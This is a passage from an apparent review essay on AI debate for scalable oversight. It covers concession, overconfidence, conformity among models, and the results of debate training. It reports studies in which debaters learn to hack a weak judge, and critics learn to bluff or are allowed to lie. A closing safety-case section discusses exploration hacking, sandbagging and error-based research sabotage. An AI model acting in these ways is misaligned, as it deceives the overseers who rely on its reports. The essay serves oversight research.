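| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that the odds are exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

The two debaters' estimates of their chances of winning should add up to 100%, so they should average 50%. Instead, the models started out overconfident and became more so after reading the other side's objections. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both ended up putting their chances at 75% or higher. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study that found similar overconfidence in college debaters, who put their chances at 65% on average.

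Overconfidence would make it difficult to get debaters to concede by rewarding them for it. Suppose a debater gets 100 points for a win, none for a loss and 40 for conceding. If its chance of winning is 20%, it should concede, because continuing would earn it only 20 points on average. But if it estimates its chance at 80%, it will, by honest mistake, turn down the 40 points and keep arguing. The reward for conceding might have to exceed 80 points, close to the value of a win, to change that decision.

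The models in Prasad and Nguyen's study date from early 2025 or before, and the policy questions they debated had no correct answer. A debater could also be confident of persuading a judge while knowing its position was wrong. The models' estimates of their chances of winning depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt told them the odds, their average opening estimate fell to exactly 50%. Training on real verdicts could teach debaters to predict their chances better, but these models had no such training.

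### How much can a refusal tell the judge?

When the rules forbid conceding, a judge learns nothing from the fact that a debater hasn't conceded. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be right, and the debater defending the wrong one would concede 30% of the time if it could, while an honest debater never would. If a debater then finishes without conceding, and the judge knows nothing about the other side, the chance that its answer is right rises to

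0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 59%.

If concessions are banned, neither the honest nor the dishonest debater ever concedes, so the figure stays at 50%. The judge also loses the concessions that would have settled the question in the 30% of cases where the dishonest debater would have given up.

The judge can still learn from debaters who aren't allowed to concede. A debater can produce a quotation its opponent left out or a test case that breaks a program, and the judge can sometimes check these on its own. But the judge can't easily tell whether a debater keeps defending a claim because it has a good reason or because its prompt requires it to. If the judge can't check the claim either, it has to rely on what it already believed, which side sounded better, or which side it read first.

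People do seem to notice when a debate has given them good grounds for a decision. In the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, human judges who read debates were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. But confidence was only a rough guide to accuracy. About a quarter of judges were at least 85% confident, and one in four of those chose the false statement. Combining judges helped a little. Majority votes by groups of three were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more.

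## Do judges do better when AI debaters may change sides?

Most experiments on AI debate make each side defend its answer to the end. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues compared this rule with *disagreement resolution*, in which two advisers look for the right answer together and either may adopt the other's. They took the idea from mediation, where a third party helps people settle a dispute themselves instead of ruling on it.

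### Looking for the crux

Two models, the advisers, answer a multiple-choice question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning and lists every point of conflict, along with which adviser has the stronger argument on it. The aim is to find the *crux*, the premise or step that the disagreement depends on. Each adviser then keeps its answer or adopts the other one, gives its reasons and reports low, medium or high confidence. Both do this at the same time, for up to five turns, stopping as soon as they agree. A weaker model, the judge, then reads their final positions and chooses an answer. It may reject an answer that both advisers support.

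The paper has a name for each move an adviser can make:

| Adviser's answer before the turn | Keeps it | Adopts the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Persistence | Overthinking |
| Wrong | Stubbornness | Recovery |

In the paper's terms, a discussion ends in a *truth consensus* if both advisers settle on the right answer, an *agreement trap* if both settle on the wrong one, and a *disagreement collapse* if they still disagree after the last turn. A debate with fixed sides always ends in disagreement.

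In one question, the debaters had to give an intermediate result in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the answer is 3/7. Claude Sonnet 4 started with 3/7 and GPT-4o with 6, which is 3 + 3 but doesn't lead to 24. They swapped answers in the first turn and swapped back in the second. In the third, GPT-4o switched to 3/7 again, and Claude kept 3/7 after noticing that GPT-4o's method, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out a 7. They ended up agreeing on the right answer, but if GPT-4o had kept 6 in the first turn, when Claude switched to it, the discussion would have ended with both of them wrong.

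The same two models also debated this question with fixed sides. GPT-4o defended 6 for five rounds, even while granting that its opponent's solution was valid. It complained that fractions made that solution complicated. The judge still chose 3/7, because only one side had shown a calculation that used all four numbers.

### A large gain for one pair of models

The experiment used 620 very hard questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at the start. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed 367 of them, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking discussed 253. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the advisers. The last row of the table shows how often the better adviser of each pair, Claude or Kimi, was right before any discussion.

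| Help for the judge | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| *Better adviser's first answer* | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points overall, but judges who read the debates did only as well as they would have by tossing a coin between the two advisers' answers. Disagreement resolution beat double consultancy, in which the advisers never read each other's arguments, by only about 5 points, and all of that advantage came from GLM and Kimi. With GPT-4o and Claude, judges did slightly better under double consultancy.

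Discussion hurt accuracy most on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three question sets. Claude started with the right answer on 63.6% of the questions where it and GPT-4o disagreed. After the two models discussed them, the judges were right only about 38% of the time.

### Who is doing the judging?

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the advisers reached agreement in 607 of 619 discussions, and it accepted their answer in 605 of them. Jiang and colleagues show that the judge's accuracy is then roughly

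T + q × D,

where T is the share of discussions that end in a truth consensus, D is the share that end in disagreement, and q is the judge's chance of picking the right side in those. D was at most 4% for either pair, so the judge's own skill could hardly affect the result. In effect, the advisers did the judging. That is awkward for a method of supervision, since the judge is there to check the advisers.

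A judge who ignored the discussions and always sided with Claude or Kimi would have scored 64.6%, more than disagreement resolution achieved. The judge would need to know which adviser was better, but could find out by testing them on questions with known answers.

The discussions did have some value. The researchers repeated the comparison on a smaller sample in which each adviser started out right about half the time, so always siding with one of them would score about 50%. Across all combinations of advisers, judges and question sets, disagreement resolution averaged 59% and debate 42%. The advisers were therefore doing more than following the stronger model. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, disagreement resolution averaged only 43%, so the judge would have done better to keep either adviser's first answers.

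Debate also did relatively better with stronger judges. For one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points behind for the other two. These differences are small and come from only that pair, but they fit the idea that a judge who can follow an argument benefits from seeing both sides defended.

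The freedom to change sides may not explain the results. Debaters had instructions to defend an answer, while advisers had instructions to find the right one. Advisers also had to list their conflicts point by point, and the judge read the whole debate but only the final positions from the advisers' discussion. The experiment did not test advisers who shared the aim of finding the truth but could not change sides, which would have helped separate these effects.

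Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the debaters' goal matters. Besides the competitive and cooperative debates described earlier, they tested one in which the models only tried to agree. It did worse than the cooperative version, where debaters kept looking for new evidence for their own positions. They attribute this to models that try to agree dropping disagreements that would have informed the judge.

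### How often did the right side give way?

Jiang and colleagues report how often each model made each of the four moves. Dividing these figures gives the chance that a model gave way in a turn when it was right and when it was wrong. If a model is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, and gives way with probability r when right and w when wrong, then the chance that it was wrong, given that it gave way, is

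w / (w + r).

| Model | Gave way when right (r) | Gave way when wrong (w) | Chance that it was wrong, if it gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% | 52% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% | 64% |

GPT-4o conceded in most turns whether it was right or wrong, so its concessions were almost no evidence that it was wrong. Even Kimi's concessions were fairly weak evidence.

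The advisers' confidence didn't help much either. The paper counts high confidence as 75%, medium as 50% and low as 25%, and scores each model by its average squared error. GLM's scores imply that it reported high confidence at least 95% of the time both when it switched from a wrong answer to the right one and when it switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) suggests measuring how often a group that starts with at least one right answer fails to agree on it. By this measure, GPT-4o and Claude failed in about 40% of discussions and GLM and Kimi in about a third, mostly because of agreement traps. Prompts that made GPT-4o or Claude more or less agreeable hardly changed judge accuracy, which stayed between 66.7% and 68.3% on the questions used for this test.

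None of these advisers were trying to deceive anyone. Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and write that a dishonest model would threaten debate and disagreement resolution in similar ways. But disagreement resolution may be more vulnerable, because a dishonest adviser can refuse to change its position until the other gives in.

Suppose an honest adviser has a 27% chance of giving way in each turn, like Kimi, and that this chance stays the same. Over five turns, it will give way at least once with probability 1 − 0.73⁵, or about 79%. For an adviser like Claude, the probability is about 95%. The discussion ends the first time the adviser gives way, and the judge will almost certainly accept the result. In a debate with fixed sides, the honest debater would still be arguing for the right answer at the end.

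### False concessions in groups of models

In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The group's final answer is usually the one most models give. No model has a side to defend, so these experiments show how models concede when they aren't penalized for it.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten groups of three models. On common-sense questions, discussion lowered the accuracy of all ten, by up to 8 percentage points. On questions about academic subjects, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%. On school mathematics, however, six of the ten groups improved.

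Models that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model shared it. This resembles the way outnumbered AI judges gave in to the majority when discussing a debate. A prompt offering a point for each correct answer did not reduce these mistakes. The models were small and are now old, and the strongest was GPT-4o-mini.

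Not every change of answer is a response to the other models. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave hard questions to five copies of GPT-4o and studied the ones on which the copies disagreed. When they asked each copy to reconsider without showing it anything new, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that survived this, 29% changed to another copy's answer once the model saw what the others had chosen, without any reasons. These 960 changes included:

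- 349 from wrong to right;
- 295 from right to wrong;
- 316 from one wrong answer to another.

Sharing reasoning did only slightly better than sharing only answers. Across all the questions, majority votes were right 77.18% of the time after copies of the model saw each other's answers and 77.35% after they also read each other's reasoning. The votes were also right 77.35% of the time when the copies had reconsidered alone. The copies changed 487 answers only after reading the others' reasoning, and 166 of these went from right to wrong, while 146 went from wrong to right.

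Bad arguments can be persuasive. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues picked cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64% of the time when another model only stated it, and 87% of the time when that model gave a plausible but faulty argument for it. The rate rose from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus.

The researchers also gave the copies predicted to be most likely to switch a prompt encouraging independence. Switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points and switches from wrong to right by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The prediction method estimated only how likely a copy was to switch, not whether switching would correct its answer.

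A model's stated reasons for giving way may come after the decision. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) made models answer immediately after reading the others' messages. When a model went on to change its answer, this immediate answer already matched the new one in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. When models reconsidered alone, the range was 13% to 35%. The arguments still mattered, since the reasoning in a message influenced models more than the bare answer did. But a judge can't assume that a model's explanation of its concession describes how it reached its decision.

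Agreement after a discussion is also weaker evidence than agreement between models that never talked. If ρ is the correlation between whether one model is right and whether another is, then three models are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. That is three if their errors are unrelated and one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the models initially disagreed, Batra and colleagues found that three copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of discussion. Copies that reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. Even after three rounds, unanimous wrong answers were 3 to 7 percentage points more common with discussion. A judge who sees that both advisers now agree may therefore have little more than one opinion to go on.

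A model can also give in to others while keeping the information behind its original answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested four models alongside scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. After giving in, three of the models still had an internal representation of the intermediate fact behind their original answer. The fourth showed this clearly only when the researchers hid its earlier answer. When they strengthened that representation, two of the models returned to their original answer.

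### When is a concession evidence?

By the formula above, a concession is strong evidence that a debater is wrong when a debater that is right would almost never concede. This can happen when the debater is told not to concede. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told models to persuade people of an assigned answer to questions about science, logic and probability. The models gave up in 8.0% of conversations when their answer was false, but in only one of 1,467 when it was true. If true and false answers are equally common, an answer that a model gives up on is about 99% likely to be false. But the models kept going in 92% of the conversations where they were wrong, so not conceding was hardly any evidence that they were right.

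A model that gives in to anyone who disagrees is at the other extreme. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had simulated users tell seven models that their answers were wrong, without giving any argument. When the user was wrong, Llama 3.3 70B gave in 96% to 100% of the time, while the two GPT-6 models gave in at most 25% of the time. Llama gave in about as often when the user was right.

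The researchers separate a model's general readiness to concede from its ability to tell good challenges from bad ones. They measure this ability as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of conversations in which the model gives in to a user who is right, F is the share in which it gives in to a user who is wrong, and z converts each share into standard deviations. A model that treats both kinds of user alike scores 0. The GPT-6 models scored 1.5 to 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Citing a textbook that the model could not look up made five of the seven models readier to concede and four worse at telling the two kinds of user apart.

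Basta and colleagues then told some of the models to change an answer only for an argument or fact that held up when checked. Among users who claimed to be experts, Llama's rate of conceding fell from 97% to 11% when the user was wrong and from 99% to 38% when the user was right. If users are equally likely to be right or wrong, the user was right in 51% of Llama's concessions before the instruction and 78% after it. Conceding less often made Llama's concessions better evidence, but Llama also rejected 62% of the valid corrections. GPT-6 Luna also conceded less often with this instruction, but it got no better at telling who was right.

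These were conversations with users, and a debater that gains by winning will have other reasons to hold out. Payoffs can also make concessions less informative. Demski's 2-point penalty, for example, could lead an honest debater to concede a true point to avoid the risk of losing more. A concession after a long argument may also show only that the other side kept going. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested eventually conceded, or suspended judgement on, claims the model had firmly rejected.

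A judge that can check the reason for a particular concession doesn't have to rely on how often the model concedes. When Claude gave up 3/7 in the number puzzle, it called its solution "overly complex", which is no reason to think the solution was wrong. Two turns later, it rejected 6 because 3 × 7 + 3 leaves out a 7, which even a weak judge can check by counting the numbers.

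## What does training to win do to debaters and judges?

When GPT-4o defended the answer 6 in the number puzzle, it still conceded that its opponent's solution was valid. A debater trained to win has no reason to make such a concession, and may learn to defend wrong answers much better than a prompted model does. But its opponent gets the same training and may become better at exposing wrong answers.

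The effect of training debaters to win depends heavily on the judge. A debater can raise its score by being right or by exploiting the judge's errors, and researchers call the second strategy *judge hacking*. If a judge keeps making the same mistake, training will teach the debaters to exploit it.

### Early training on stories

In a 2023 update, Anthropic described training versions of its model Claude 2 on the stories from the New York University experiments, with the story hidden from the judge. One model argued for both answers to each question, and its reward for each argument increased with how strongly the judge favoured that answer. The judge, also a model, learned from the correct answers at the same time.

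Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%. The debaters also became more persuasive, but this did not clearly make a given judge more accurate, so the improvement probably came from training the judge.

Earlier models at Anthropic had struggled to engage with an opponent's arguments, so these debaters wrote only opening statements and never saw each other's. This made the set-up closer to double consultancy than to debate.

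Arnesen and colleagues gave each debater a second speech, in which it could respond to the other's first. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, again on hidden stories and with assigned answers. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts on earlier debates and then kept fixed. Training raised the debater's estimated chance of beating an average version of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

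Training a consultant did not make the judge more accurate, though the judge sided with the consultant more often, 50% of the time at the end compared with 36% at first. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before training, while the consultants seemed to quote less. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted text was repeated from its first. The consultants' skills also carried over less well to a different judge, which suggests that they had partly learned what persuaded the judge they trained with.

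The evidence that the debaters' replies helped is weaker. Across all stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% with double consultancy. Judges also did as well when each side gave one speech, with no replies, as when each gave two. In a sample debate about why a family is travelling through space, each debater's second speech accuses the other of misinterpreting a character's words, which is little help to a judge who can't read the story.

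Even the 2-point difference may not come from the replies. The advisers in double consultancy had trained without an opponent, so they may have learned worse habits than the debaters.

### Solving problems in front of a critic

Some experiments in 2026 used a solver and a critic instead of two debaters with assigned answers. The solver chooses its own answer, so researchers can measure whether training improves the answers themselves.

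At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as both solver and critic on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone and did not change during training. It voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. For comparison, the researchers also trained the solver without a critic and, separately, on the true answers.

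| Source of the solver's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes, after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last methods. The 2-point improvement is small and comes from four training runs with a critic and three without. More importantly, without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising after the peak while the solver's accuracy fell. One form of judge hacking appeared in about 90% of the solver's answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

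With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This would be especially useful on problems without known answers, where developers could not see accuracy starting to fall and so would not know when to stop training.

One of the problems shows what a critic could add. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in that order, and the secretary types the top one whenever there is time. Letter 8 is finished before lunch. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters. A solver trained without a critic answered 2⁷ = 128, reasoning that each of the first seven letters either remains or doesn't.

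The solver wrongly assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The secretary may already have typed it, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all 128 possible sets of remaining letters gives 704. The judge repeated the solver's argument for 128 and accepted it. A critic could have exposed the error just by asking what happens if letter 9 was typed before lunch.

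In a sample debate from later in training, the critic did find the flaw. The solver had to find the smallest value of an expression, and gave a value that the expression can't take. The critic pointed out that an equation in the solution had only one real root when it needed three positive ones, and the judge ruled against the solver. The debate ended with the critic's objection, so the solver had no chance to deny the lost point.

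### Why the critic stopped conceding

The solver did not reply to the critic, so only the critic could concede, by agreeing that a solution was correct. It was instructed to do this, and early in training it often did. But the critic earned nothing if all eight votes went to the solver, and an eighth of a point if its objection swayed just one vote. A critic instructed instead to make the strongest case against every solution behaved the same way by the end of training.

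In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues say the critic is allowed to lie. Users will see only the solver's first answer, so the critic's honesty doesn't matter if its objections improve that answer. The post compares the critic to a lawyer who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty.

However, a critic that hacks the judge can ruin the solver's training. In early experiments that didn't limit the length of objections, the critic won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the debaters.

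They also tried rewarding the critic whenever the judge reached the correct verdict, so that it would benefit from conceding when the solution was right. The critic improved only slowly. It learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well when its reward depended only on that, but convincing the judge was harder, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from. An honest concession is of little use if the judge doesn't act on it. This kind of training also requires the correct answers, which people won't have for the questions where they most need debate.

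Offering the debaters a draw did not help either. In preliminary experiments, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

In another version, the solver could reply to the critic. The reply made no difference with the usual judge, so the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to under fifty words. The weakened judge stayed reliable longest when the debate included a reply, and the solver's accuracy then nearly matched its accuracy with the usual judge and no reply.

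The solver was told to argue as hard as it could against the objection in this reply, so the extra turn helped even though neither side had a reason to concede. It may have helped by letting the solver expose false objections, which would give the critic less to gain from bluffing.

### How can answers improve while the judge gets worse?

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent project that trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, in a similar way on easier mathematics problems. The solver's answers kept getting more accurate there too, even though the critic learned to win with baseless objections and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

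This is possible because the solver learns from the difference between what right and wrong answers earn. Suppose half of its answers are right, and consider two ways in which the judge could get worse:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 70% | 40 points |
| After the critic hacks the judge | 30% | 10% | 60% | 20 points |
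| After the solver hacks the judge | 95% | 95% | 50% | 0 points |

In the second row, the judge wrongly rejects most correct answers, but the solver is still more likely to win with a correct answer than with a wrong one. In the third row, a correct answer doesn't improve its chance of winning. If wrong answers become easier to defend than correct ones, training will make the solver worse, as happened when Google DeepMind trained one without a critic.

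The harm from a critic's false objections therefore depends on how people use the debate. If they use it only to train the solver, rejecting a correct answer may just slow learning, but if they use the verdict to decide whether to trust an answer, every such error matters.

The two projects also differed in how much their models had to learn. According to Kenton and colleagues, Qwen3-30B could already solve most of its problems and recognise most correct solutions, so the researchers who trained it limited the length of its reasoning to make the task harder. Gemini was initially slightly worse than the judge at solving its problems, and had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions. The Qwen results come from a single set of training runs, so they may be partly due to chance.

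### More rounds or stronger critics?

The research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether a critic has to improve along with the solver. As a cheap substitute for training, it used *best-of-N selection*, which means generating many responses and keeping the one that does best with the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 objections to each solution and 20 replies to each objection, at a cost of about $500 per problem. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated the chance that the solution was correct.

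The researchers could then calculate how accurate the chosen solution would be if the solver, the critic or both picked their best responses. They did this for 28 problems: programming tasks, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean.

For programming problems, choosing the judge's favorite solution lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding the solver's reply raised accuracy further. A reply also helped with the visual puzzles but hurt with the Lean proofs. For programming and puzzles, giving the solver more room to think helped less than adding a debate, but for Lean it helped more.

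Choosing the strongest objections and replies made no measurable difference to average accuracy. All of the critics had instructions never to concede, so they attacked every solution even when their objections weren't selected for strength. The experiment therefore compared ordinary critics with more persuasive ones and did not test a critic that could concede.

On some programming problems, a stronger critic did help by finding an input that made the program fail. One program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a star-shaped network. For a walk starting at the centre of a star with two outer points, the formula gives 6. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after a weak objection whose calculation also gave 6, but 0% after a stronger objection whose calculation gave 4.

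The correct number is 5. The first step reaches one of the outer points. Each trip back through the centre then takes two steps and has an even chance of reaching the other outer point, so these trips add 4 steps on average. Both the program and the calculation that convinced the judge were therefore wrong. The solver could have truthfully corrected the critic's arithmetic, though its own program would still have been wrong.

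When a working counterexample was beyond even the strongest critic on another problem, selecting stronger objections lowered the solver's accuracy.

In a follow-up analysis posted under the study, averaging the judge's estimates over several ordinary objections helped a lot. Using only the most damaging objection added little, except on programming problems where the solver could reply. An average is less affected when one objection misleads the judge.

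Arcadia's finding seems to conflict with the preliminary experiments at Google DeepMind, where a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. But selection gives a solver only a limited choice of responses to each problem, whereas over a long training run it can learn which errors a fixed critic usually misses and use them on new problems. Arcadia also stresses that its sample was too small to detect a modest benefit from a stronger critic. Its problems may also have been too easy, since a better critic can't help much when the solver is nearly always right.

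### Did anyone measure concession?

None of these studies counted how often debaters conceded or evaded a lost point, and most left little room for it:

| Study | Who chose the answer | What was hidden from the judge | Room to concede a lost point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Researchers | The story | None, because neither side saw the other's argument |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Researchers | The story | One speech each after seeing the other's opening |
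| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Solver | Nothing in the problem | The critic could agree, and the solver could reply in some versions |
| Arcadia Alignment | Solver | Nothing in the problem | None, because the instructions forbade it |

Kenton and colleagues come closest, but they don't report how often the critic conceded or how often its concessions were correct. Without those figures, we can't tell whether a critic that concedes less often has improved by no longer agreeing with wrong solutions or has only learned to bluff when the solution is right.

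The differences between the studies also limit what we can conclude from their accuracy figures. When the judge can't see the story, training can help the judge just by making debaters quote more of it. When debaters are assigned answers, accuracy measures how well the judge chooses between two sides, but not whether training makes a model more likely to give the right answer.

In the mathematics experiments, a lost point may not settle the verdict, because the judge rules only on the final answer and a solver can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When a critic proves a step wrong, the judge may still have to solve the problem itself to decide who wins, which removes part of the advantage that debate has in theory.

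Researchers could more directly measure the effect of refusing to concede. They could give a solver a correct objection to a solution with a known error, and record whether it admits the error, denies it or changes the subject. Running this test before and after training would show whether the solver had learned to hide lost points, and comparing the judge's verdicts for each type of response would show whether hiding them worked.

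### What the safety case needs from training

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2025 concerns a system that helps an AI company with its own research. In their example, it works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends out a report. The operators then reset the data centre. According to a summary by UK AISI, the developer would have to defend four claims:

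1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies against each other.
2. When both play that well, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps this share from growing while the system is in use.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

The Google DeepMind study provides a little evidence on the first claim. Kenton and colleagues tested solvers and critics against slightly earlier and later versions of their opponents. Both seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, without cycling back to earlier strategies. But debaters can stop improving before they reach their best strategies. The solver's accuracy levelled off below the level reached by training on the true answers, and the researchers don't know why.

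UK AISI is particularly concerned about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. For example, a critic might never raise a good objection, in order to hide a flaw from people. Evidence on this is mixed. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, training overcame the instruction and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They call this a mild test, because the model was following a prompt and had no lasting aim of its own. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed down training meant to remove deliberate underperformance.

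The second claim depends on the judge, so judge hacking affects it most directly. UK AISI expects random errors to average out during training and worries about consistent ones. In a Google DeepMind experiment on competition mathematics, a critic with a word limit kept the judge's errors from dominating the solver's training. The judge in the safety case would be a model that imitates people, so the developer would also have to show that it imitates them accurately and that people are good at judging research questions. None of these training experiments tested that.

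UK AISI's summary also requires both debaters to be honest when they play their best strategies. The trained critic didn't meet this condition, since it rarely agreed even with correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues accept such a critic because they care only about the solver's first answer, so their results can't be used as they stand to support that part of the safety case. A developer could instead try to prove that the solver will be right even when the critic isn't honest.

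The solver's error rate is hard to compare with what the safety case requires. Its best average accuracy with debate was 74.7%, so about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Most of these errors probably came from a lack of mathematical ability, because the solver made nearly as many after being trained on the true answers. But the safety case defines honesty as giving correct answers, so honest mistakes count as dishonesty, as lies do.

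There is even less evidence about obfuscated arguments, because these debates had no recursion and Guan and Hou's small models never learned to play prover-estimator debate competently.

The last two claims concern what happens after the initial training, which none of these experiments covered. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions before its next update, and sabotaging a research project requires at least 50 bad ones. With an error rate of 1%, it would make about 10 mistakes, too few for sabotage even if it chose them to do as much harm as possible. With an error rate of 10%, it would make about 100, which could be enough. The developer would therefore need to know the error rate on real research tasks, which usually have no answer key.
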